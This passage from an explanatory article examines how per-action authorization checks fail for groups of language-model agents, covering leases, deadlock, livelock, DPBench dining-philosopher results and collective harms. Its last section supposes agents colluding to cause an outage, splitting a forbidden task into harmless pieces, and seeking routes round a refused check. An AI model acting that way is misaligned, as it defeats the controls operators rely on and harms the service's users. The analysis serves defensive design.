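The maintenance slot is a lock: one agent holds it until that agent releases it. If the holder fails, the lock still preserves mutual exclusion, but no other agent can take the slot. If agent 1 crashes or ends its job without calling the release tool, agent 2 waits forever. Locks can also leave agents waiting for each other in a circle, and an agent that holds a lock through a long stretch of model reasoning keeps the others waiting.

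A lease is a lock that expires. The holder can renew it, but if the renewal doesn't arrive in time, the slot becomes available to others. Expiry removes the endless wait but brings back the gap between check and use, because agent 1 can now lose the slot without doing anything. Agents built on language models are especially exposed to this because a model may reason for much longer than expected, and a tool or a human approver may be slow. Checking the clock before acting helps only a little, since the command can still sit in a queue until the lease has expired.

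The Amazon outage also shows how leases can fail under load. A management system holds a lease on each physical server that runs customers' virtual machines, and it has to complete a check with each server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to run out during the outage. As a precaution, Amazon does not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease, and this left too few servers available. When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out, and retries added to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and the last leases were restored at 5:28 a.m.

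Fencing tokens deal with commands that arrive after a lease has expired. A fencing token is a number that increases with each new lease. The holder attaches it to every command, and whatever carries out the command rejects numbers below a current minimum. In the following example, all commands to take a replica offline go through one controller:

1. At 1:00, the lease service gives agent 1 a ten-minute lease with token 7. The controller's minimum is 7.
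2. At 1:10, agent 1's model is still working out how to install the update, and the lease expires.
3. At 1:11, agent 2 asks for the lease. The service raises the controller's minimum to 8, confirms that R1 is up, and gives agent 2 a lease with token 8.
4. At 1:12, agent 2 takes R2 offline with token 8.
5. At 1:13, agent 1 finally sends its command to take R1 offline with token 7. The controller rejects it because 7 is less than 8, and R1 goes on serving customers.

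At 1:11, the service must raise the minimum before it confirms that R1 is up. If it checked R1 first, agent 1's command could take effect between the two steps, and agent 2 would receive its lease with R1 already going down. Once the minimum is 8, agent 1 can no longer take R1 offline. If the service also waits for any command the controller has already accepted, the result of its check stays true unless R1 crashes.

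The example depends on the shared controller. If each replica kept its own minimum, R1 would have no record of token 8 and would accept token 7. This problem doesn't arise when two agents write to the same file, because the file's server receives both tokens.

A token also cannot undo a command that arrived in time. If agent 1 had taken R1 offline at 1:09, R1 would not come back when the lease expired a minute later. R1 would still be down at 1:11, so the lease service would have to keep agent 2 waiting. The controller would also have to keep accepting agent 1's command to bring R1 back online, despite the old token. For the replicas, then, the right to begin a shutdown can safely expire at a set time, but the slot has to stay occupied until R1 is running again. If agent 1 never finishes, agent 2 again has to wait until someone intervenes.

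### Why Faramesh does not close the gap

Fatmi lists check-to-use races among the limits of any check at the moment of execution. Eliminating them entirely "would require global state locking", which conflicts with a design in which actions do not wait for each other. This is plausible if the locking must cover every fact that any policy might read, but a company that wants to uphold one known rule can lock much less. The maintenance slot requires locking only one value, which agents that pay invoices or answer customers never touch.

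Elsewhere in the same paper, Fatmi claims that limiting how long permits are valid avoids the ambiguity between check and use. An agent that waits too long has to obtain a new decision. This limits how outdated a decision can be, but both permits in the table above were only four seconds old when the agents used them. Fatmi's admission that some races remain is more accurate than this claim.

Faramesh's permits also contain a fingerprint of the state on which the decision was based. If the tool compared this fingerprint with the current state in the same atomic step as the shutdown, it would reject agent 2's permit. The prototype rejected all 50,000 attempts to use permits from an outdated snapshot, but Fatmi describes these as attempts under an old version of the policy, so they provide little evidence about replicas that change status. Comparing the whole state would also invalidate permits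 after irrelevant changes, such as a payment by another agent.

The design also leaves room for races because the check reads *S* but never changes it. Updates, such as adding a payment to a running total, follow only after the permit and depend on what the action did. This keeps the decision function simple and repeatable, but until the update, the state contains no sign of an action that Faramesh has already permitted, so a second request can pass on the same facts. An operator could work around this by offering the reservation as a separate tool. Faramesh would check the call to that tool, the tool would set the slot atomically, and a shutdown policy would require the caller to hold the slot.

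Faramesh's protection against double execution covers only copies of the same action, so it does not stop two different actions from breaking mutual exclusion. For each action fingerprint, the system keeps an entry that moves from "none" to "pending" to "final". The change to "final" uses a compare-and-swap, which in a single atomic step replaces a value only if it is still the expected one. Workers that arrive while the entry is pending wait and receive the same decision.

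"Take R1 offline" and "take R2 offline" have separate entries, so both changes succeed, just as both transactions succeed in write skew. None of the million identical requests in Fatmi's test ran twice, but that result doesn't show that the mechanism prevents conflicts between different requests. The same mechanism could enforce mutual exclusion if its entry stood for the maintenance slot instead of the action, since both agents would then compete for one entry.

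### Version checks in S-Bus

Another approach lets agents work without reserving anything, then rejects a change at the end if it is based on outdated data. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applies this to agents that share written material, such as designs and notes. The S-Bus server stores the material in pieces called shards, each with a version number that goes up by one with every change.

In Khan's definition, a structural race occurs when two agents read a shard at version *v*, each prepares a change, and both save their changes against version *v*, with no new read after the first save. The definition depends only on the order of reads and writes, so a program can find a race in a log of requests without understanding the text.

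In Khan's example, several agents work on a bug in the web framework Django. Two of them read a shared description that names PostgreSQL as the database. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite. The first two write a migration script and a set of tests for the wrong database, and no error appears. This example does not strictly meet the definition, because the agents save to different shards. It is closer to the replica problem, where each agent reads one thing and changes another.

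S-Bus handles both cases. Whenever an agent fetches a shard, the server logs the shard's name and version. When the agent later saves a change to shard *k*, the server takes a lock and goes through three steps before letting go of it:

1. It compares the logged version of every other shard the agent has read with the current version, and refuses the change if any of them differ.
2. It compares the current version of *k* with the version the agent expected, and refuses the change if they differ.
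3. It saves the change and increases *k*'s version number.

If each replica's status had its own shard, both agents would read both shards at version 1. Agent 1 then saves "R1 offline", which raises R1's shard to version 2. When Agent 2 tries to save "R2 offline", S-Bus rejects it because the log records that Agent 2 read R1's status at version 1. The agents would have to save these entries before acting on the servers, because S-Bus protects only the text about a replica. Khan also assumes that agents cooperate and do not invent version numbers. Each shutdown command would therefore still need a check to stop an agent that acted without a successful save.

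The protection covers only reads that the server observes. In one of the main experiments, agents fetched 26.1% of the shards they relied on in the same step and took the rest from their conversation history. S-Bus keeps its log for a whole session, which brings coverage to 99.8% of the shards that agents claimed to have used. But a language model judged 32% of those claims unfounded, a human annotator judged 49% unfounded, and Khan concludes that true coverage is below 70%. If agent 2 gets R1's status only from another agent's message, S-Bus has no version to compare, and write skew is possible again.

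In a test where agents competed heavily for the same shards, they made 472,750 attempts to save changes. The servers rejected 427,308 of these as conflicts, and none of the changes they accepted was corrupt. These totals cover S-Bus and two versions of the service built on the established data stores PostgreSQL and Redis. They support Khan's claim that S-Bus is as safe as those systems, but they are not evidence that it is safer.

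In another experiment, which is more informative about agents, groups of four agents designed data pipelines together. Each agent was responsible for one part and read all four. Without the version check, 590 of 639 saved changes were based on an outdated version of another agent's part, while with the check, none of 638 were. Outdated reads were therefore normal when agents worked in parallel on this task. The check refused about 15 saves per run, roughly one for each successful save, and the refused agents reread the material and retried.

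An agent can also lose several conflicts in a row. For a conflict rate *c*, Khan estimates the chance of success within *K* attempts as 1 − *c*ᴷ. With 16 agents competing for one shard, *c* was 0.856, so an agent making the default five attempts would succeed about 54% of the time by this formula, although the paper gives 47%. The estimate assumes that conflicts are independent, but Khan expects real ones to come in bursts, which would lower the chance of success.

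Khan also used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach. With three agents, the checker explored 20,763,484 distinct states and found no violation of the version rules. This is strong evidence that the procedure's logic is correct at that size. A separate computer-checked proof covers any number of agents but relies on one unproved axiom. Neither result covers the actual program, which has been compared with the model only through testing. There is also a known gap when S-Bus runs on several servers. If the leading server fails, the new leader may accept a change without the full check for about five milliseconds.

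S-Bus does not check what the text means, and Khan claims no guarantee about that. When each agent had its own shard, the results were coherent in every run, whether the agents had read current or outdated material. When all of them wrote to one shard, the results contradicted themselves in 100% of runs with the version check and 85.6% without it. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including the incompatible ones, whereas without it later changes overwrote earlier ones. A language model judged the coherence, and no human had validated its judgements on this measure, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. A shared maintenance plan still shows how contradictions can arise. S-Bus can ensure that agent 2 has fetched the line "R1 goes offline at 1 a.m." before it adds "R2 goes offline at 1 a.m.", but it will accept both lines.

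## Why can agents deadlock when every action is approved?

The maintenance slot keeps both replicas from being offline at once, but a job may require more than one thing that only one agent can use at a time. Suppose the company now wants a fresh backup before each update, and its backup drive can serve only one agent. Each agent has to hold both the slot and the drive before it can start. One night the following happens:

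1. Agent 1 asks for the slot. The slot is free, so the check permits the reservation.
2. Agent 2 asks for the drive. The drive is free, so the check permits this too.
3. Agent 1 asks for the drive. Agent 2 holds it, so the check defers the request.
4. Agent 2 asks for the slot. Agent 1 holds it, so the check defers the request.

Neither agent will ever continue. Yet the check permitted agents to reserve only free resources, and permitting either of the last two requests would have broken mutual exclusion. The problem began at step 2, when the check allowed agent 2 to reserve a drive that agent 1 was going to need.

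### Four conditions for a deadlock

Operating systems have had this problem since they began running several programs at once. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, identified four conditions that hold in every deadlock. For the two agents, they are:

1. Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can hold the slot, and the same goes for the drive.
2. Hold and wait: each agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
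3. No preemption: nobody takes the slot or the drive away from an agent that is still using it.
4. Circular wait: agent 1 waits for agent 2, and agent 2 waits for agent 1.

You can find a circular wait by drawing an arrow from each held resource to any resource its holder is waiting for. Here one arrow runs from the slot to the drive and another from the drive back to the slot. If there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, a deadlock exists exactly when the arrows form a closed loop. If a resource has several interchangeable units, a loop can exist without a deadlock, because an agent outside the loop may return a unit that an agent inside it can use.

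The first three conditions follow from the company's own rules, and it has reasons for them. For example, if it took the slot away from agent 1 while R1 was half updated, agent 2 could cause another outage. The fourth condition depends on what both agents hold and request, so it is a property of the group.

A check with access to all reservations could deny agent 2's request at step 4 instead of deferring it. Agent 2 would then not be waiting for anything, so no loop would form. But agent 2 would still hold the drive that agent 1 needs and would be unable to do its own job. The denial helps only if agent 2 then releases the drive, which the check cannot make it do.

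### The banker's algorithm

Deferring agent 2's request at step 2 would have avoided the deadlock. Agent 1 could then have taken the drive, finished its update and released both resources. The banker's algorithm, devised by Edsger Dijkstra, can detect when to defer a request for an available resource. Its name refers to a bank that lends from limited funds to customers with agreed credit limits.

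CSU Stanislaus' *Examples of safe and unsafe systems* illustrates the problem with 12 tape drives. The same numbers apply when three agents share 12 identical test servers. Each agent declares its maximum claim in advance, which is the largest number of servers it may need at once.

| Agent | Maximum claim | Holds now | May still request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

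The agents hold nine servers, so three are free. A state is safe if there is some order in which all the agents can finish, even if each one first requests everything it has claimed. Let *f* be the number of free servers, *h*ⱼ the number that agent *j* holds, and *n*ₖ the number that agent *k* may still request. The state is safe if the agents can be put in an order such that, for every agent *k*:

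*n*ₖ ≤ *f* + the sum of *h*ⱼ over all agents *j* that come before *k*

The state in the table is safe. Agent 2 can take two of the three free servers, finish and return all four, which leaves five free. Agent 1 can then take those five, finish and return ten. That is more than enough for agent 3, which may need seven.

Now agent 3 requests one more server. The request passes a check on availability, because three servers are free, and a check on the claim, because agent 3 would hold three servers and may hold nine. Granting it leaves two servers free. Agent 2 can still finish, which leaves four free. But agent 1 may still request five and agent 3 may still request six. If they do, both wait forever while four servers sit unused.

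The banker's algorithm defers any request that would leave the system in an unsafe state. Course notes from the University of Washington work through the same figures and conclude that the third process has to wait. Here, it has to wait until agent 1 finishes or returns at least two servers, no matter how many are free in the meantime.

NYU's *Operating Systems* (2008) explains that a system in an unsafe state is not yet deadlocked and may never be, because processes do not always request everything they have claimed. If agent 1 turns out to need only four more servers, every agent finishes. According to Williams College's *The banker's algorithm*, once the state is unsafe, the outcome depends on the processes and no longer on the system that allocates the resources. Coffman and colleagues report the theorem that a system can guarantee it will avoid deadlock from a given moment on if and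 only if its state at that moment is safe.

### Why the claim has to come first

The banker's algorithm decides on one request at a time, just before it takes effect, so it is a per-action check. It would fit Faramesh's formula *B*(*A*, *P*, *S*) if the state *S* contained every agent's holdings and maximum claim. Many systems already record holdings, but a maximum claim concerns what an agent may do later.

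Suppose agent 1 had claimed nine servers instead of ten, while the servers each agent holds, their past actions and agent 3's request all stayed the same. The request would now be safe, because four servers will be free once agent 2 has finished, and agent 1 can request at most four more. The right answer to agent 3 therefore depends on agent 1's plans, so no check can determine it from the present state and the history alone. However, the check requires only an upper limit on how many servers agent 1 may need, not its whole plan.

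A check can also deny any request beyond an agent's ceiling, so the guarantee does not depend on honest claims. The guarantee still requires every agent to eventually finish and return its servers. An agent that claims too little may get stuck halfway through its work, while one that claims too much makes others wait unnecessarily. NYU's *Operating Systems* (2003) lists among the algorithm's limitations that users often do not know their maximum, so they guess high and the system becomes very cautious. In the extreme case, all three agents claim all 12 servers, and only one can hold any at a time, because once two agents hold some, neither is certain to get the rest.

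Good estimates are likely to be especially hard to get from agents built on language models. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such agents often form their plans as they go, and that they read far more than they change, for instance when searching a whole code repository. The algorithm has found little use even in ordinary software. Course notes from the University of Virginia say that fixed rules are far more common, and their author knows of no modern software that uses the algorithm.

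### A fixed locking order

One such rule avoids deadlock without claims. The company gives every lockable resource a number, say 1 for the drive and 2 for the slot. An agent may request a resource only if its number is higher than those of all the resources the agent already holds.

This rule makes a circular wait impossible. In a circular wait, each agent holds one resource and waits for the resource held by the next agent in the loop. Under the rule, the resource an agent waits for always has a higher number than the one it holds. The numbers would therefore have to rise at every step around the loop and still return to the first number, which is a contradiction.

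A history-aware check can enforce the locking order using only the numbering and a record of what the requesting agent holds. It needs no information about other agents because the locking order, unlike the ban on circular waits, can be split into one rule per agent. The order is strict enough that if every agent follows it, no circular wait can form.

However, the check refuses some harmless plans. Agent 1 may not reserve the slot first and the drive second, even if it is the only agent working that night. An agent that holds the slot and then discovers that it needs the drive has to release the slot and start again. This is a minor nuisance for a program whose steps are known in advance, but it will happen more often to an agent that plans as it goes. As with any lock, an agent that never releases what it holds also keeps the others waiting, even without a loop.

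A locking order prevents circular waits only among the resources it covers. Coffman and colleagues describe how IBM's OS/360 operating system acquired storage, devices and data sets in a fixed order at the start of each job step. This prevented some deadlocks between steps, but programs could still create a circular wait through a separate locking facility that did not follow the order.

The same paper describes two other preventive rules. A system can require each task to request everything it needs at once, which removes hold and wait but may leave resources unused for long periods. Or it can require a task to release everything it holds whenever a request is refused, which works well only if the task can save its state and resume later. An agent can release the backup drive under the second rule, but not the slot while its replica is offline.

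### Undoing a deadlock

A system can also let deadlocks happen and then break them. *SyncPlan* (2026) describes a coordinator that gives language-model agents plans with explicit waiting steps, such as waiting for a teammate to arrive. The system records which agent is waiting for which and checks this record for loops at every time step. When it finds one, the coordinator makes a new plan. The system can detect these loops because the waits are written into the plans.

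If the agents hold locks, one of them has to give something up to break a loop. Coffman and colleagues describe a method that assigns a penalty to taking away each type of resource and searches for the way to break the loop with the lowest penalty. In the example, the company should take back the drive, since it would lose only an unfinished backup.

Databases usually resolve a deadlock by choosing one transaction, undoing its changes and running it again later. Lyu and colleagues explain that this method works badly for agents. An agent that changes a live cluster of servers has to make the change for real to see the result and continue. Its changes have therefore already taken effect by the time a deadlock occurs, and the locking system has no general way to reverse them.

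They also measured how often agents deadlock under two-phase locking, a standard database method in which each transaction locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. On ten sets of tasks that forced agents to compete, the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial. They finished only 1.04 times as fast as if they had worked one after another, so locking removed nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. Because the tasks were chosen for their conflicts, the deadlock rate does not show how often agents would deadlock in ordinary work. The team also used the comparison to promote its own alternative. But the explanation is plausible. A model may reason for minutes while holding locks on everything it has read, whereas a database transaction typically takes milliseconds.

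Agents can also form a loop by waiting for each other's messages. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives a rule that prevents this. When agent *a* asks agent *b* a question, *a* goes to sleep and *b* wakes up. If *b* was asleep, waiting for a reply from *c*, the system cancels that wait. So *b* is waiting for nobody when *a* starts to wait for it, and the new wait cannot complete a loop. The rule covers only waits for replies, so two agents that follow it could still deadlock over the slot and the drive.

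### Livelock and starvation

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress, because each one's actions force the others to start again. In a small example from Lyu and colleagues, agent 1 must set *x* to half of *y*, and agent 2 must set *y* to half of *x*. Whenever one agent changes a number, the system notifies the other, which then corrects its own result.

Suppose both numbers start at 8. Agent 1 sets *x* to 4. Agent 2 learns of this and sets *y* to 2, so agent 1 changes *x* to 1, agent 2 changes *y* to 0.5, and so on without end. If agent 1 had finished before agent 2 started, the result would have been 4 and 2. Each change is a correct response to the latest information, so there is no reason for a per-action check to refuse it. Lyu and colleagues solve the problem by ranking the agents in advance. The system notifies only the higher-ranked agent of the other's changes, so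 the lower-ranked agent never has to adjust and the corrections stop.

A rule for preventing deadlock can cause livelock. Suppose the company requires agents to release everything they hold when they are refused something. Agent 1 takes the slot and agent 2 takes the drive. Each is refused the other's resource and releases its own. Both then try again at the same moment, with the same result. If each agent waits a random time before each new attempt, the cycle is very unlikely to last long.

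Starvation means that one agent waits forever while others make progress, and it can happen without a loop. If the check always gives the slot to whichever agent asks first after a release, a slow agent may lose every time. The banker's algorithm also allows starvation, because a steady stream of small jobs can keep a large request waiting even though each postponement is correct on its own. NYU suggests that the system stop admitting new processes once an hour until all the current ones have finished. Coffman and colleagues warn of a related problem: a job with heavy requirements may acquire several valuable resources and then wait a long time for the rest, while no other job can use the ones it holds.

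All three problems violate the requirement that every waiting agent eventually gets its turn, but they need different remedies. A search for loops finds deadlocks but misses the two agents that keep correcting their numbers and the slow agent that always loses the slot.

### When authorization itself stops the work

Besides failing to prevent endless waiting, the check can also make agents wait. Suppose the policy requires an engineer to approve every installation. Agent 1 reserves the slot at 1 a.m., takes R1 offline and asks to install the update. The check defers the request until the engineer arrives at 9 a.m. R1 is down and agent 2 cannot start for eight hours, although no agent has done anything wrong.

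This becomes a deadlock if the engineer will approve the installation only after reading a test report from agent 2, and agent 2 needs the slot to run the test. Agent 1 is waiting for the engineer, the engineer for agent 2, and agent 2 for agent 1. A program that searches only the record of locks will find no loop, because that record includes only agent 2's wait for the slot. To find the loop, the program would also need a record of pending approvals and what each one depends on.

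The company could require approval before an agent reserves the slot. Then no agent would hold the slot while a human decides, but more time would pass between check and use.

Rules about who may do what can also make a job impossible to finish. A separation-of-duty rule requires different people or agents to perform certain steps, so that no one can both make a change and approve it. Suppose one agent has to install the update on R1 and a different agent has to certify R1 before it goes back online. Both agents are qualified to install updates, but only agent 1 is qualified to certify.

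Agent 1 asks to install the update. It is qualified, and no earlier action could conflict with the separation rule, so the check permits the action. Neither agent can now certify R1, because the separation rule bars agent 1, which installed the update, and agent 2 is not qualified. R1 stays offline until a human changes the rules or certifies it. If agent 2 had installed the update, agent 1 could have certified R1.

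The underlying problem, known in computer science as the workflow satisfiability problem, is to determine whether every step of a job can be assigned to a qualified agent without breaking the rules about which steps need different agents. A system could check this before each step and block any assignment that would make the rest of the job impossible. This check would have stopped agent 1 from installing the update. The banker's algorithm similarly permits an action only if it leaves some way for everyone to finish.

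With a handful of steps, a computer can try every assignment of agents to steps. Large jobs can be much harder, even when every agent is qualified for every step and the only rules are that certain pairs of steps need different agents. Each step can be drawn as a point and each agent represented by a colour, with lines joining the pairs that need different agents. A valid assignment is then a way to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Nobody knows a method that can quickly determine in every case whether such a colouring exists.

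For agents, a lack of information is probably the more serious obstacle. The check can take later steps into account if the company has written down the steps of the job, but not if an agent invents them as it works.

### How often do language models deadlock?

Dijkstra's dining philosophers are the classic illustration of deadlock. Several philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, everyone holds one fork and waits for the one on their right.

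*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) puts language models in the place of the dining philosophers. In each run, copies of one model play all the philosophers for up to 30 time steps. An agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. It eats automatically once it has both forks, and then both become free again. An agent can take a fork only if it is free, so every successful move has passed a simple check on a single action.

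In the main test, five agents choose their moves at the same time and cannot communicate. In another version, they take turns. The table shows the share of runs that count as deadlocks. Each figure is based on 20 or 30 runs.

| Agent | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
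| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% |

No model did better than random moves at avoiding deadlock, even though the models were instructed to avoid it. Identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same choice at the same time, and random moves break this pattern. With so few runs, though, the gap between GPT-5.2 and random moves could be due to chance.

The broad definition of "deadlock" used here includes any moment when all the forks are taken and nobody has two, even if an agent could still release its fork on the next move. It also includes runs that reach the time limit before everyone has eaten enough. The high figure for Claude Opus 4.5 when agents take turns comes from runs that timed out. Its agents chose to wait in about 36% of their moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and most of their other moves were failed attempts to pick up forks.

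Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often. One round of messages before each move made almost no difference, and 86.7% of runs still deadlocked. With three rounds, none of the 20 runs deadlocked, and with five rounds, one did. After three rounds, only 76.2% of the agents' moves matched what they had announced. Letting agents remember the last few time steps did not help noticeably.

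When the number of philosophers rose from five to ten, the deadlock rate fell from 90.0% to 10.0% for Gemini and from 76.7% to 16.7% for Llama. This does not mean that larger groups of agents are safer in general. At a round table, each agent competes only with its two neighbours, and a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork. If ten agents all needed the same two resources, two of them would be enough to cause a deadlock.

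Deadlocks also disappeared in 20 runs when a single paragraph of instructions told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This is a fixed locking order, because the forks can be numbered so that everyone following the instruction takes the lower number first. The group ate 0.733 meals per time step, the most under any condition tested with five Gemini agents, but shared them the least evenly. An instruction in a prompt relies on the model to follow it, whereas a check could refuse any agent that reached for the wrong fork first.

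The paper concludes that whether the models deadlock depends on the arrangement around them, not on their capability. The experiments with Gemini show that the arrangement matters a great deal, but the conclusion is too strong because deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% across models under the same arrangement, and most variations were tried on a single model.

A second study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026), tested newer models in 630 episodes with five, ten or fifteen philosophers. The agents take turns in a random order, eating is a separate action, and each agent has only five turns. An episode counts as a deadlock when every philosopher holds exactly one fork and is waiting for the other. The results below are for five philosophers, with 30 episodes per model. The average number of meals is calculated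 from the reported rates.

| Model | Deadlocks | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 0.5 |

These rates show that several strong models of early 2026 still ran into deadlocks when they acted one at a time. They cannot be compared directly with the rates in *DPBench*, because the turn order, instructions and run length all differ, so they do not show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2. They are also a poor guide to models released since.

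Mistral-Small rarely deadlocked, but its philosophers never ate. It still scored 0.827, close to the best score of 0.866, because a run without a deadlock earned a full point and meals added little. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also used this score as the reward for training Qwen3-14B. The trained model deadlocked in 90.0% of episodes, and its philosophers ate less than half as much as the original model's. They did only one training run and did not establish whether the reward caused the decline.

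## Can agents jointly do what none was authorized to do?

Deadlocked agents leave authorized work undone. Agents can also complete something that nobody authorized, even though a check approved every step. Fatmi leaves the correctness of an agent's intent outside Faramesh's scope. For a group of agents, the term "collective intent" can mean three things:

- Accumulation: several agents make the same kind of harmless contribution, and the total does harm.
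- Assembly: agents make different contributions that are harmless apart but together complete something forbidden.
- A shared goal: agents pursue a result together and know that they are doing so.

### Accumulation: ten agents and one service

Suppose a web service runs on 100 servers and needs at least 60 of them in the evening. Ten agents maintain it, and the policy lets each agent take up to 10% of the servers offline for repairs. One evening, each agent asks to take a different ten servers offline. Each request is within the limit, so the authorization check permits all ten, and the service has no servers left.

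The first four requests do no harm, since 60 servers remain. The fifth looks exactly like the others, but it leaves the service with fewer servers than it needs. Rewording the policy does not help much. If 10% means a tenth of the servers still running, each agent removes fewer than the one before, but the fifth request still leaves too few, about 59, and after ten requests only about 35 remain.

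A cumulative limit solves the problem. The check keeps the number of offline servers, *r*, in its shared state and permits a request to take *x* more offline only if *r* + *x* ≤ 40. It reads and updates *r* in one atomic step. Four agents can then start their repairs, and the other six wait until servers return. A budget split between agents can be protected with the same kind of running total, but here *r* falls when a repair ends.

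As long as taking servers offline is the only way to reduce capacity, the limit holds whatever the agents intend, even if all ten are trying to bring the service down. But somebody has to choose the right quantity to count. If each agent slowed the servers down instead of removing them, *r* would stay at zero even as capacity fell.

### Loan decisions that add up to discrimination

Some totals are harder to limit because no single decision adds a fixed amount to them. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) consider a bank that uses many programs to decide on loans. They point out that under fair-lending law, the bank's legal risk can depend on the overall pattern of its decisions. They work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander but do not claim that Santander uses the systems they describe.

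Their argument starts from two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has little credit history, so the programs' estimates for it are less certain. Each program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

*score* = *estimate* − *λ* × *uncertainty* + *random error*

The program approves the loan if the score reaches a threshold. A local check tests only whether applicants with the same score, in the same circumstances, get the same decision.

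Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.5 and a *λ* of 0.3, but their uncertainties are 0.30 and 0.65. Without the random error, their scores are 0.41 and 0.305. With a threshold of 0.35, the program approves the first and refuses the second. The local check finds nothing wrong because the scores differ.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such programs over 400 time steps, with 20 repetitions. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 0.05, the highest value they allowed, to 0.41, and no program failed its local check. In a second version, a monitor compared the approval rates, reduced the authority of a tenth of the programs whenever the gap was too wide, and fed corrections back to them. This kept the gap at 0.052.

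These results come from a simulation with synthetic applicants, in which the programs followed simple formulas rather than using language models. The widening gap follows from the set-up, because the simulation raised *λ* step by step to represent programs becoming more cautious in response to shared losses. The monitor could read the true gap directly, which the paper calls idealized, and the paper does not estimate what such a monitor would cost a real bank.

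The example is also weaker evidence about multiple agents than the paper's title suggests. A single program using this formula would also approve the two groups at different rates, and checking its approval rates could reveal the difference. The failure arises because the local check tests consistency, while the bank's rule concerns outcomes. The paper presents the simulation mainly as an example of shared signals and unequal data quality, not as proof that discrimination emerges from strategic interaction.

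A series of approvals shows accumulation more clearly. Suppose an applicant needs approval from five programs in a row to get a loan. Each program approves 90% of one group and 86% of the other, a gap of 0.04, which is within the bound of 0.05. If the five decisions are independent, 59% of the first group and 47% of the second get a loan. The overall gap is 0.12, although every program would pass a check on its own outcomes.

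A check that tracks overall approval rates could detect this gap, but choosing which decision to block would be harder. Approving the next applicant because of their group could itself be unequal treatment, so it makes more sense to pause the programs and review their rules.

### Assembly: when different actions complete a forbidden whole

Suppose agent 1 prepares test data and is allowed to copy records into a test folder. Agent 2 works with outside contractors and is allowed to make the test folder public. Agent 1 copies customer records into the folder, agent 2 publishes it, and now anyone can read the records. A limit on the number of copies or publications would not have prevented this, because each happened only once.

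De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list six ways in which local controls can fail to protect the whole system. One is this problem, which they call control-plane non-compositionality: valid permissions combine into an unauthorized chain of action. Another is that agents leak information through shared memory or messages. Their simulations test neither failure.

To prevent the leak, the check needs a description of the forbidden whole:

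**G** ¬(*folder public* ∧ *folder contains customer records*)

A per-action check whose state includes the folder's status can enforce this rule whichever agent acts first. It blocks publishing a folder that contains customer records and copying customer records into a public folder. As with the replicas, the check and the state change must be one atomic step.

Writing a description that covers every way of causing the harm is harder. Listing forbidden combinations of actions soon becomes impractical. With 50 tools, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, even without considering the order of the calls or their arguments.

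Describing the forbidden result covers more cases, because the folder rule applies however the records got into the folder. The folder rule still misses routes that avoid the folder, such as agent 1 putting customer records into a report that agent 2 then publishes. A rule that customer records must never become public would cover both routes. To enforce it, the check would have to detect the records in every copy, summary and translation, and a language model can easily reword them.

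### What does a shared goal require?

Accumulation and assembly can happen without any agent knowing that the others exist. A shared goal requires more than this, and more than several agents having the same goal. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Shared Intention* (1993), analysed what it means for people to intend to do something together. In his example, two people share an intention to paint a house if:

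- each intends that the two of them paint the house;
- each intends that they do so because of both people's intentions, and through plans that fit together;
- all of this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Their plans can differ or be incomplete, but it must be possible to carry out both. If one person insists on painting the whole house red and the other insists on blue, their plans do not fit together.

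Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two AI researchers, added an account of what keeps a team together in *Teamwork* (1991). Members of a team are jointly committed to a goal until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies. A member who privately discovers one of these things tries to let the others know instead of simply stopping. This distinguishes a convoy, where a driver who leaves has to tell the others, from cars that happen to take the same road.

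People disagree about whether language models have intentions in the full sense. For controlling agents, it is enough to ask whether their behaviour depends on a common goal and on what they expect each other to do. By that standard, ten agents with the same instruction to save electricity do not share a goal if each shuts down ten servers without considering the others. Ten agents also do not share a goal if a central planning agent gives each of them a harmless-looking piece of a forbidden task, because the workers may know nothing about the planner's goal.

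Now suppose the ten agents agree to bring the service down, and each takes ten servers offline. Their requests can be the same as if they had acted separately, so checking each request may not reveal the shared goal. The cumulative limit still prevents this outage, without anyone having to work out what the agents intended.

The difference may appear only after the check refuses a request. An agent that wants to repair servers can wait, while agents committed to causing an outage will look for another way, such as flooding the service with traffic, and will tell each other what works. A limit on how many servers can be offline does not cover these other methods. The company would need a rule about the result, for example that the service must keep enough spare capacity to answer its customers, and a check on every tool that can affect that result.

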